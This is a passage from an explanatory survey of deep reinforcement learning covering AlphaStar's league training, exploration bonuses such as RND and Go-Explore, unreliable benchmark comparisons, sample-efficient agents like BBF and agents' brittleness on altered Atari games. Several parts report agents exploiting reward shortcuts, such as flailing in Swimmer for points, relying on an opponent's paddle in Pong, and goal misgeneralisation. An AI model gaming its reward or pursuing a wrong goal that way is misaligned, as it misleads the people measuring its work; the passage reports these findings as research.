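StarCraft II is usually a contest between two players. Each gathers resources, builds a base and an army of up to hundreds of units, and must scout to see what the other is building. The three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg, have different units and buildings. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) put the number of possible actions at each step at about 10²⁶.

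An agent that explores at random makes almost no progress in such a game. If it has learned to fight with ground units, it will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it cannot yet use them. To benefit, it would have to construct the right buildings over thousands of steps and then handle the aircraft well. DeepMind therefore first trained a network for each race to predict human players' actions in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players. The network also received a summary of the player's strategy, including the first 20 units and buildings, so it learned many ways to play. These imitation agents already ranked above 84% of human players.

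Reinforcement learning then improved them, with V-trace for the policy and a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The human games continued to influence training. AlphaStar paid a penalty for drifting away from the imitation policy, and in some games earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human replay. In small-scale tests, Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each use of human data added. The ratings start from 0 for a program that never acts:

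| Agent | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| The game's "very easy" built-in opponent | 418 |
| The game's "elite" built-in opponent | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting away | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

When an agent started from imitation but was not kept close to human play afterwards, reinforcement learning added only 84 points. The tests were much shorter than the full training run, so they don't rule out an agent learning StarCraft II without human games, given far more experience.

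During training, the critic also received information about the opponent's side of the game, which made its estimates less noisy. Agents trained this way won 82% of their games against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22% for agents trained without it. The policy never received this information, and the finished agent does not need a critic.

### Why self-play goes in circles, and the league

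Strategies in StarCraft II can beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. Suppose aircraft beat ground units, anti-aircraft units beat aircraft, and ground units beat anti-aircraft units. An agent that trains only against its latest copy starts with ground units, switches to aircraft, then to anti-aircraft units, and finally back to ground units. Each switch beats the previous strategy, but the agent has made no overall progress and may have forgotten how to counter the earlier strategies.

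One remedy, called fictitious self-play, is to train against all past versions equally. An agent can't then neglect the old strategies, and in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of its policies approaches one that no opponent can exploit. But it wastes most of its games on old versions that it already beats every time. AlphaStar chose harder opponents more often:

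probability of playing opponent B ∝ (1 − chance of beating B)ᵖ

With *p* = 2, if an agent beats three past opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games.

In the small-scale tests, plain self-play produced an agent rated 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 from a mixture of self-play and this rule. But the self-play agent forgot more, and its win rate against the past version it found hardest was 46% on average, compared with 71% for the mixture.

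Even a large collection of past versions may contain no opponent that attacks a particular weakness. DeepMind therefore trained other agents to look for weaknesses, in a population it called the league:

- Main agents, one per race, are the ones that DeepMind wanted to make strong. They play each other, past versions of every agent in the league, and in particular opponents that they used to beat and no longer can.
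- Main exploiters train against the main agents. An exploiter may rely on a trick that would fail against anyone else. Once it beats the main agents in over 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league stores a copy of it and resets it to the imitation policy to look for something new.
- League exploiters look in the same way for strategies that beat the whole league.

Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The full league trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 TPUs with 16,000 games running at a time, and stored almost 900 past players. *Prioritized League Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* (2024) notes that league training requires a large cluster, which makes the result hard to reproduce. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an open-source version, but only for Zerg.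 Its developers had no access to the official rankings.

### The January matches and the Grandmaster rating

DeepMind first presented AlphaStar in January 2019, with recordings of ten games played the previous month against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. AlphaStar won all ten. According to *AI and Wargaming* (2020), training took 14 days, during which each agent experienced up to 200 years of play.

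Players objected that the contest was unfair. A person has to move the camera to see each part of the map in detail, but this version of AlphaStar could see details everywhere its units were, and could issue precise commands in very fast bursts. It also played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map, and TLO normally played Zerg. In a further game, MaNa beat a prototype that had to use a camera.

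The later version had to move a camera and could make at most 22 separate actions in any five seconds. It responded about 110 ms after each observation and chose in advance when to look next, on average 370 ms later. As Protoss, it averaged 187 effective actions per minute and peaked at 587, while its human opponents averaged 165 and peaked at 1,814. TLO, who had joined the project and co-authored the paper, said its control "doesn't feel superhuman". It still had some advantages over human players, such as the ability to select units anywhere on the map.

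The limits weakened the agent less than the critics' argument would suggest. Using a camera reduced an imitation agent's win rate against the built-in elite opponent from 96% to 87%. Halving the permitted number of actions lowered the trained agent's rating only from 1,540 to 1,536, while removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suspected that an agent with unlimited speed spends its training perfecting small fights instead of learning new strategies.

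AlphaStar then played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment:

| Race | Won, of 30 final games | Rating | Above this share of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, the highest league. Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the system as the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without any restrictions on the game. TLO's rating of 6,336 was still higher than any of AlphaStar's, so reaching the top league did not mean that AlphaStar could beat the best players.

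### Human help, weaknesses and transfer

The two projects relied on people in different ways. OpenAI Five used human games only to vary the items that heroes bought in training, but its designers wrote a detailed reward and scripted parts of its play. AlphaStar played the full game with a much simpler basic reward, but it needed nearly a million human games to reach its level in the training time it had. OpenAI Five is therefore better evidence that self-play can discover strategy, while AlphaStar is better evidence that a learned agent can handle a complete game.

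Their tests also differed in how well they could expose weaknesses. OpenAI invited thousands of teams to beat OpenAI Five and published the number that did. AlphaStar's opponents did not know whom they were playing and had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of test measures average strength, not how easily someone could exploit the agent over repeated games. They had stopped an earlier round of tests because people identified AlphaStar's account after 50 games. In training, the main exploiters kept finding ways to beat the main agents, although less often over time. The league therefore made AlphaStar harder to exploit but did not show that it had no weaknesses left.

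Neither agent could play another game. OpenAI Five's inputs described Dota 2's heroes, spells and items, and the surgery technique only transferred it from one version of the game to the next. Even within StarCraft II, AlphaStar needed a separate network for each race. The methods were easier to reuse. OpenAI used the same training system for its robot hand, and Berner and colleagues expected it to work for any two-team contest that researchers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. Few problems outside games meet that condition. AlphaStar's method also requires a large archive of expert play.

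Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, describe how DeepMind's games research later shifted from mastering single games to building one agent that can follow instructions in many games, using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse.

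## Exploration when rewards are rare, from 2016

AlphaStar started from human games, and OpenAI Five earned rewards for about 20 intermediate achievements. An agent without such help has to find its first reward itself. If rewards are sparse (long stretches of play earn nothing), random moves may almost never reach one. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game in which DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames.

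### Why random moves fail in Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge has three levels of 24 rooms each, most of them full of traps. The first reward is a key in the first room. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the moves needed to get it: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then onto a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump to avoid an enemy and climb one more ladder.

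The chance of reaching a reward by random play shrinks with every correct move the task requires. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, and any mistake sends the agent back to the start. Random play succeeds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰). An ε-greedy agent does no better, because its value estimates contain no useful information until the first reward arrives.

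*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that in Montezuma's Revenge a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Distributed learners such as IMPALA collect enough experience to reach about 2,500 points without any special exploration method, but later rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even with perfect play. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that a strong form of Monte Carlo tree search, a look-ahead method, scored 0 because the game has too many states to search.

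### Pseudo-counts

One remedy is to add a novelty bonus *i* to the game's reward *e*, so that the agent learns from *e* + β*i*, where β sets the weight of the bonus. In a small problem, the bonus can be 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state. This rule has mathematical guarantees, but an Atari agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so nearly all its counts would be 0 or 1.

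Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced N with a pseudo-count that also rises when the agent sees similar screens. They trained a density model, which estimates how probable a screen is given the screens seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model learns from it, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model simply counted, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), where *n* is the total number of screens. Solving for N gives

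N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one more look at a screen raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.03, N is about 2. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, N is about 196. The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which is ten times as large in the first case as in the second.

After 50 million frames, a Double DQN agent with this bonus had seen 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level, while an agent without it had seen two. By 100 million frames the bonus agent averaged 3,439 points. Part of this success came from mixing the actual return into the Q-learning target. Without that change the agent still explored widely, but its value estimates deteriorated and its scores soon fell.

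### Curiosity and the noisy television

An agent can also measure novelty by how badly it predicts what will happen next. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this form of curiosity to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, and notes that a flaw soon emerged. If the environment contains a television showing static, the agent can never learn to predict the next image. The error stays high, so the agent can keep earning a bonus by watching the screen. Schmidhuber's solution was to reward the decrease in error instead of the error itself, but this takes a lot of computation with large networks.

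Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried to remove irrelevant details before making the prediction. One network learns features φ from which it can tell which action led from one screen to the next. It has no reason to represent leaves moving in the wind, since they don't help identify the action. A second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its error is the bonus:

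i = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the prediction, η is a scaling factor, and the squared double bars denote the sum of squared differences. Pathak and colleagues found this bonus crucial in a nine-room maze with a single reward up to about 350 steps away. An agent trained only on curiosity also got through much of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and then explored later levels faster than an untrained agent.

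These features filter out only the noise that the agent cannot influence. In a later experiment, such an agent had a remote control for a noisy television. Because the static then depended on the agent's actions, the agent was vulnerable to it again.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues chose a prediction problem whose answer involves no chance. A target network *f*, with random weights that never change, converts each screen into a list of numbers. A predictor network f̂ learns to produce the same numbers for the screens the agent has seen. The bonus for reaching a screen *s* is the predictor's error:

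i(s) = ‖f̂(s; θ) − f(s)‖²

The random network distillation (RND) predictor's error is small for screens like those it was trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. Suppose a coin toss leads to one of two screens. An agent that tries to predict the next screen will be wrong about half the time, however long it trains. The RND predictor is given whichever screen appears, so after enough tosses its error is small for both.

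Burda and colleagues trained an agent with PPO and separate value functions for the bonus and the game's reward. The bonus return continues after the agent dies, since otherwise the loss of all future bonuses would make it too cautious. The game return stops at death, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and repeat. The table compares RND with two similar agents after about 2 billion frames:

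| Game | RND | No bonus | Next-screen prediction bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

These tests used sticky actions, meaning that the emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent that predicted the next screen ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It could never predict whether its next step would cross the boundary, so the doorway acted as a noisy television.

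RND was the first method to beat the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the emulator's internal state. Its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms but rarely finished the level. The level has six doors but only four keys, and the last room is behind two of the doors. To reach it, the agent has to leave two easier doors closed and give up the immediate reward for opening them, and the bonus was too small to make up for that loss.

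### Never Give Up: novelty on two timescales

All these bonuses fade as a place becomes familiar, even if it is the only route to somewhere new. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, combined a bonus that resets with every game and one that fades over the whole of training:

i = i_game · min( max(α, 1), 5 )

The agent computes i_game from a memory of the states it has visited in the current game, described by features like those of Pathak and colleagues. It adds up the similarities between the current state and its nearest neighbours in memory to get a rough visit count, and the bonus is about 1 divided by the square root of that count. The agent empties the memory when a new game starts, so the first room earns a high bonus again in each game. The factor α is based on the RND error and is high for screens that have been rare across all of training.

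Suppose the agent has visited a state about four times in the current game, so i_game is about 0.5. If the state is new to training and α = 3, the bonus is 1.5. Once the state is familiar and α drops below 1, the bonus is still 0.5.

An exploration bonus that never disappears could distract the agent from scoring. Never Give Up, which builds on R2D2, therefore trains one network to learn 32 policies that weight the bonus differently. The weight, β, ranges from 0 for a greedy policy that ignores the bonus to 0.3 for the most exploratory policy. The greedy policy plays in the final test, and it benefits from what the network learned while exploring.

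In one experiment, the agent moved through mazes whose walls changed colour at random at every step. It learned to follow each branch to the end before turning back. An RND agent learned only to avoid the walls, because moving back and forth between two squares produced endless new images. Although RND resists unpredictable outcomes, it can still get stuck when images never repeat.

After 35 billion frames per game, Never Give Up beat the human reference in 51 of 57 games. In Pitfall, it averaged 8,400 points and crossed 14 rooms before its first reward. No earlier agent had scored above zero in that game without demonstrations, hand-made features or control of the emulator. But Never Give Up's median human-normalised score was 1,354%, below R2D2's 1,921%, partly because exploring interfered with learning in games where exploration was unnecessary.

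### Agent57 and MEME

Never Give Up spent equal time on all 32 policies, however useful they were. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) added a bandit, a rule for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Each option is a policy with its own β and discount factor γ, with γ between 0.99 and 0.9999. The bandit picks a policy at the start of each game and records the score at the end. It favours policies that have scored well recently or have seldom been tried, and it discards old results because the policies keep changing. During training, it picks at random half the time. In Gravitar, it favoured more exploratory policies early on and greedier ones later.

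Agent57 also uses separate networks to estimate returns from the game and from the bonus. In a small test, the agent had to find a coin in an empty room, and taking the coin ended the game. The greedy policy should go straight to the coin, while the most exploratory policy should avoid it and visit the rest of the room. A single network had trouble learning both policies when the bonus was large, and using separate networks largely solved this.

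Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to pass the human reference in all 57 games. It did so in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but the last, Skiing, took 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play. Skiing is hard mainly because of its delayed reward, not because it requires exploration. The only reward comes at the end and depends on the total time, including a five-second penalty for every missed gate, so the agent has to work out which much earlier moves lost time. A discount factor (γ) of 0.9999 made it possible to learn this. Adding a bandit that chose only among discount factors, with no novelty bonus, raised the number of games in which R2D2 passed the human reference from 52 to 54.

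Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, kept Agent57's exploration bonus and bandit but made the learner more efficient. Their agent, MEME, passed the human reference in all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. It trains all 32 policies on every recorded game, not just the policy that played it. It also computes targets with the current network, so a rare reward affects the value estimates of earlier states sooner. To keep training stable, it skips any update that would push an estimate further from the target network's when the two already differ too much. In tests on eight games, undoing this change to the targets reduced performance most.

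To pass the human reference, MEME needed 9 times fewer frames than Agent57 in Road Runner and 721 times fewer in Skiing. It still trains a separate network for each game, and Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye were again among the last games in which it passed that reference.

### Go-Explore: return, then explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues argued in *First return, then explore* (2020) that exploration bonuses leave two problems unsolved. An agent that explores part of one corridor and then turns to another may never go back, because it has used up the bonus along the way. If it does try to go back, the random moves it makes to explore may kill it before it arrives.

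Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image and treats all screens with the same image as one cell. It then repeats a simple loop:

1. Pick a cell from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. Return to it by restoring the saved state of the emulator.
3. Take 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one so that the agent keeps moving in one direction.
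4. Add any new cells, and replace the stored route to a known cell if the new route is shorter or scores higher.

This produces a fixed sequence of moves that would fail if anything changed, so a second phase trains a policy on the best routes, much as it could on human demonstrations, while sticky actions disturb the game.

The archive works even better when researchers define the cells by hand, using the agent's room and position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, its level and keys:

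| Version | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Restores the emulator, cells from shrunken images | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Restores the emulator, hand-defined cells | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Returns by playing, hand-defined cells | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |

The 1.7 million points exceed the human world record of 1.2 million. But a real robot cannot jump back to a saved moment, and neither could most of the agents that Go-Explore beat. Ecoffet and colleagues replied that researchers train most robot policies in simulators. They also built the version in the third row, which uses PPO to train a policy that plays its way back to a chosen cell along the best known route. This policy can also explore after it arrives, and it discovered over four times as many cells as random actions did.

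That version of Go-Explore can beat people without restoring the emulator, but it relied on hand-defined cells. The version without hand-defined cells restored the emulator, and Kapturowski and colleagues object that its way of shrinking images is highly specific to Atari. However, Go-Explore's final tests used sticky actions, whereas Agent57's main results came from easier, mostly deterministic games. MEME later achieved similar results with and without sticky actions.

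A cleaner test of the central idea used a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for placing an object on the correct shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames, and neither did an agent with a count-based bonus that used the same cells as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves, and the policies trained on those routes succeeded in 99% of trials. Since the count-based agent used the same cells, Go-Explore's advantage over it came from returning to cells before exploring further.

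### How much the bonuses help elsewhere

New exploration methods often came with longer training or a stronger learner, which made it hard to tell what the bonus contributed. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) added several bonuses to the same Rainbow agent, tuned them on Montezuma's Revenge and trained for 200 million frames per game. The bonuses clearly beat ε-greedy exploration in that game, and the 2016 pseudo-counts matched newer methods, with about 5,000 points. In five of six other games known for hard exploration, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy. In easier games, pseudo-counts usually lowered the score, while RND and Pathak and colleagues' curiosity roughly matched ε-greedy.

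The comparison put RND at a disadvantage, since it had a tenth of its original training and no separate value functions. But results from Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, with far longer training, partly support the same conclusion. R2D2 without a bonus scored 13,300 in Gravitar and 32,500 in Private Eye, well above RND's original results. Adding RND to R2D2 raised its score in Montezuma's Revenge from 2,300 to 10,400 but lowered it in Private Eye to 19,500. Some games had seemed to need better exploration mainly because DQN was a weak learner, though Montezuma's Revenge did need it.

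Later work kept refining the prediction problem. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) trains a model to predict the internal features of an older copy of itself, and uses the training error as the exploration bonus. It beat both RND and the method of Pathak and colleagues on the ten Atari games where exploration is hardest, but those results don't show whether it helps or hurts in ordinary games.

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses an inconsistency in RND. Two equally unfamiliar screens can start with very different errors because both networks begin with random weights. The new method draws the target network's output from a normal distribution instead of fixing it, which makes it possible to analyze mathematically how the bonus shrinks. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, but a neural network may give similar states similar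 distributions.

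## Data hunger, unreliable experiments and brittle agents, from 2017

Exploration bonuses looked less useful once Ali Taïga and colleagues compared them on equal terms. Many other comparisons between deep reinforcement-learning algorithms were just as unreliable, because chance, tuning and code details can change a score more than the algorithm does. Researchers also found that agents need far more practice than people, and that a strong agent may fail when a game becomes easier or an opponent plays strangely.

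### Same settings, different results

Training starts with random network weights, the agent explores at random, and the environment may be random too. A number called the seed sets these random choices, and researchers usually average a few runs with different seeds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the seed. They then averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the difference between the two learning curves was statistically significant (p = 0.0016).

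There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some splits will differ a lot by chance. The experiment therefore shows that five runs can be misleading, but not how often. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement-learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five runs or fewer, as did their own paper. Some papers reported only the best few of their runs.

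Results also depended on an algorithm's settings. When Henderson and colleagues enlarged PPO's policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300, its return on the Hopper task fell from 2,790 to 61. The same change raised TRPO's return slightly, from 2,674 to 2,980. With the larger network, each PPO update changed the policy about 33 times as much, so a lower learning rate might have restored its performance. A researcher who tunes a new algorithm but runs an older one with unsuitable settings can easily make the new one look better.

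Different implementations of the same algorithm also produced different results. On HalfCheetah, with the same settings, three public implementations of TRPO scored 1,939, 834 and 205. Three implementations of DDPG scored 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573.

The choice of tasks can also determine which algorithm scores best. Of the four algorithms that Henderson and colleagues tested, DDPG had the highest return on HalfCheetah and the lowest on Hopper, where exploratory noise easily makes the body fall. In Swimmer, an agent can earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing. Its learning curve rises and levels off as it would in successful training, even though the agent has not learned to swim. Henderson and colleagues recommended showing videos of the learned behaviour alongside the scores, using more random seeds and significance tests, and publishing all code and settings.

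### How much of PPO's advantage came from its code

PPO's standard code contains nine additions that the original paper described barely or not at all. For example, it divides rewards by a running measure of their spread, rescales observations and lowers the learning rate during training. None of these depends on PPO's clipped objective. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, removed the additions from PPO and gave similar ones to TRPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each average return in the table:

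| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On Walker2d, standard PPO beat plain TRPO by 501 points, but PPO without the additions trailed plain TRPO by 56. On Hopper, changing only the core algorithm accounted for 99 points of a 470-point gain. On Humanoid, TRPO with the additions beat PPO.

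The last row seems to conflict with the original PPO experiments, in which an agent with neither clipping nor a penalty did worse than random play. But Engstrom and colleagues tuned the version without clipping separately, including which additions it used, so careful tuning can apparently replace much of what clipping does. Clipping also failed to keep the probability ratios within their limits. The old and new policies are identical at the start of each update, so every ratio is 1. The first step is therefore the same with or without clipping, and the objective does not stop it from pushing ratios past the limits.

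These results cover three simulated bodies, and Engstrom and colleagues tested every combination of only four of the nine additions. PPO is still the simpler algorithm, but the higher scores that helped make it popular came largely from implementation details that would also have improved TRPO.

### Comparing algorithms from a few runs

More runs would reduce the effect of chance, but five runs on each of 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) used Atari 100k, a test that needs less computation because it has 26 games and allows about two hours of play on each. They ran five published algorithms 100 times per game, then repeatedly drew small samples from these runs to see what a laboratory with only three or five runs might have reported.

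Median scores varied so much that a reliable comparison needed 50 to 100 runs. Even with 100 runs each, two identical experiments could differ by 20%. Inconsistent scoring also distorted comparisons. An algorithm called CURL had seemed better than an older one, DER, partly because its developers reported maximum scores instead of scores at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it far exceeded CURL's published result.

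"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" (2021) recommended replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which is the mean of the middle half of the scores, pooled over all runs and games. Suppose eight runs have human-normalised scores of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 1.3, 2 and 20. The mean is 3.05, of which the last run contributes 2.5. The median is 0.5 and would not change if the 0.1 fell to 0. The interquartile mean is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.3) / 4 = 0.6. It excludes the outlier, and because it uses more of the scores than the median does, it varies less from one experiment to the next.

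However, the interquartile mean does not reflect how badly an agent does in the worst quarter of its runs, even if it fails completely in them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also proposed the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of 1. In the example, the shortfalls are 1, 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and three zeros, so the gap is 0.49.

They also asked researchers to report a 95% confidence interval. To calculate one, a program draws a new set of runs for each game from the existing runs, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. This works well with ten runs, but with three the interval tends to be too narrow.

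When Agarwal and colleagues applied these methods to published results, many apparent improvements became doubtful. On a set of simulated-body tasks, most algorithms did not reliably rank above the ones they had reportedly beaten. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, several algorithms reported as improvements had only a 50–70% chance of outscoring their predecessor on a randomly chosen game. They also note that the original Rainbow results came from a single run. Small differences in Rainbow's ablation, such as the effect of removing double Q-learning, may therefore be noise.

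Statistical practice has improved somewhat since then. Agarwal and colleagues released their methods as a free library, rliable, and the textbook-style introduction *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches those methods. The two Atari 100k studies described below both report interquartile means with confidence intervals. But *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) still describes experiments with few seeds as common. These examples suggest that reporting has improved more than the number of runs, though they are too few to establish what the whole field does.

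### Learning Atari in two hours

Atari 100k allows an agent 100,000 decisions of four frames each, or 400,000 frames in total. That is 111 minutes of play, about as much practice as the professional tester had before setting the human scores. The 2015 DQN used 200 million frames, 500 times as many.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, a descendant of Rainbow that passed human level on this test, with an interquartile mean above 1. BBF was the first model-free agent to do so. EfficientZero, a model-based agent, had done it earlier, but BBF needed less than a quarter of EfficientZero's computing time.

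BBF learns more than DQN from the same amount of play by updating its network more often. DQN makes one update every four decisions, or 25,000 updates over 100,000 decisions. BBF makes eight updates per decision, or 800,000 in total. The number of updates per decision is called the replay ratio.

Simply raising the replay ratio usually fails. A network that trains many times on a small amount of early experience fits it too closely and then learns poorly from what comes later. Researchers call this decline in the ability to learn plasticity loss. The remedy, which Nikishin and colleagues proposed in 2022, is to erase part of the network periodically. Every 40,000 updates, BBF gives its final layers new random weights and moves the weights θ of its convolutional layers halfway towards random values φ:

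θ ← 0.5θ + 0.5φ

At eight updates per decision, the reset happens every 5,000 decisions, or about five and a half minutes of play. The replay memory is kept, so the network can relearn from the agent's earlier experience. SR-SPR, the agent BBF builds on, moved these weights only 20% of the way, and the stronger reset worked better. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that resets balance plasticity against forgetting, and perhaps also reduce overfitting, but their experiments do not separate these explanations.

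After each reset, BBF learns quickly at first and more precisely later. Over the next 10,000 updates, its multi-step targets shrink from ten steps to three and its discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 5% of its value at a discount factor of 0.97 and about 74% at 0.997.

BBF's network has 15 layers, compared with five in DQN, and each layer is four times as wide as in the original IMPALA network it is based on. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged SR-SPR's network without BBF's other changes, its performance collapsed. BBF also penalises large weights and learns to predict its own features of future screens, so it can learn even when it receives no reward. Removing this prediction task lowered BBF's score substantially.

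Schwarzer and colleagues developed BBF on the 26 test games, so they might have overfitted it to them. To check, they tested it on 29 other games, with sticky actions. These games were harder, but BBF still roughly matched DQN's final performance with 1/500 as much play, and most of its design choices helped even more than on the original 26.

The interquartile mean leaves out BBF's worst games, and no agent had reached human level in all 26 games without using far more than two hours of play. The comparison with people is also loose, because a human tester already knows a great deal about objects, ladders and enemies, while BBF must learn everything from the screen. BBF also needs more computation to learn from less experience, and one run takes about ten hours on half of a high-end GPU. That tradeoff suits a robot, whose experience is slow and expensive to collect, but is less useful when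 a simulator can easily generate more experience.

Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, combined five BBF networks into one agent. Each network learns from its own replay memory, and the agent averages their Q-values to choose actions and build targets. If the networks' errors were independent, averaging five estimates would cut the variance of the error to a fifth. The experiments used a replay ratio of 2 and five seeds per game:

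| Agent | Weights | Interquartile mean | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1× |
| One enlarged BBF network | 210 million | 0.72 | 14× |
| Five BBF networks | 195 million | 0.96 | 8× |

Five separate networks clearly used the extra weights better than one large network did. The gain over ordinary BBF is less certain. The ensemble beat it in 15 of 26 games, but an agent no better than BBF would have more than a one-in-four chance of winning at least 15. The ensemble also may not be the best use of the computation. Raising BBF's replay ratio from 2 to 8 takes about four times as many updates, and in Schwarzer and colleagues' tests BBF scored above 1 at the higher ratio. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect their ensemble to benefit from a higher ratio too, but they lacked the computing resources to test this.

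### Easier games, lower scores

Atari agents usually train and test on the same game, so a high score may depend on features of that game that have little to do with playing it well. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by changing the games. The games' source code is not public, so their tool, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. It offers more than 224 variations of 33 games, most meant to be no harder than the original. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. One version of Kangaroo removes the monkeys and falling coconuts.

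In Pong, the change also shows that agents had learned to use the opponent's paddle as a guide to the ball. The computer opponent always moves its paddle towards the ball's height, so the paddle's position indicates where the ball is. In the altered version, the opponent stops moving whenever the ball travels towards the agent. The ball behaves as before, but agents return it less well. Maps of which parts of the screen influence an agent had not revealed this reliance, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

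Blüml and colleagues tested DQN, PPO, IMPALA and several other agents on variations of games without further training, and compared them with about 130 people on 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played a variation for 15. People scored higher on the variation in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The agents' scores fell in most games. IMPALA coped best of the pixel-based agents but still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. Its average over a wider set of variations stayed above the human reference.

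Some agents received a list of objects and their positions instead of the image. Colour changes hardly affected them, but most still did much worse when the rules or movements changed, so the problem is not only visual.

The comparison favoured people because they always played the variation last, after the most practice, and could adapt during its 15 minutes, whereas the agents could not learn at all. Blüml and colleagues also chose variations on which most agents did badly and people seemed likely to do well. The results therefore show that such failures are easy to find, but they do not measure how often a random change would cause one. A lower score is also not enough to identify the cause of a failure. In Pong the shortcut is known, but an agent facing a road full of parked cars may fail simply because the images are unlike any in its training. Some of these failures resemble goal misgeneralisation,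 in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

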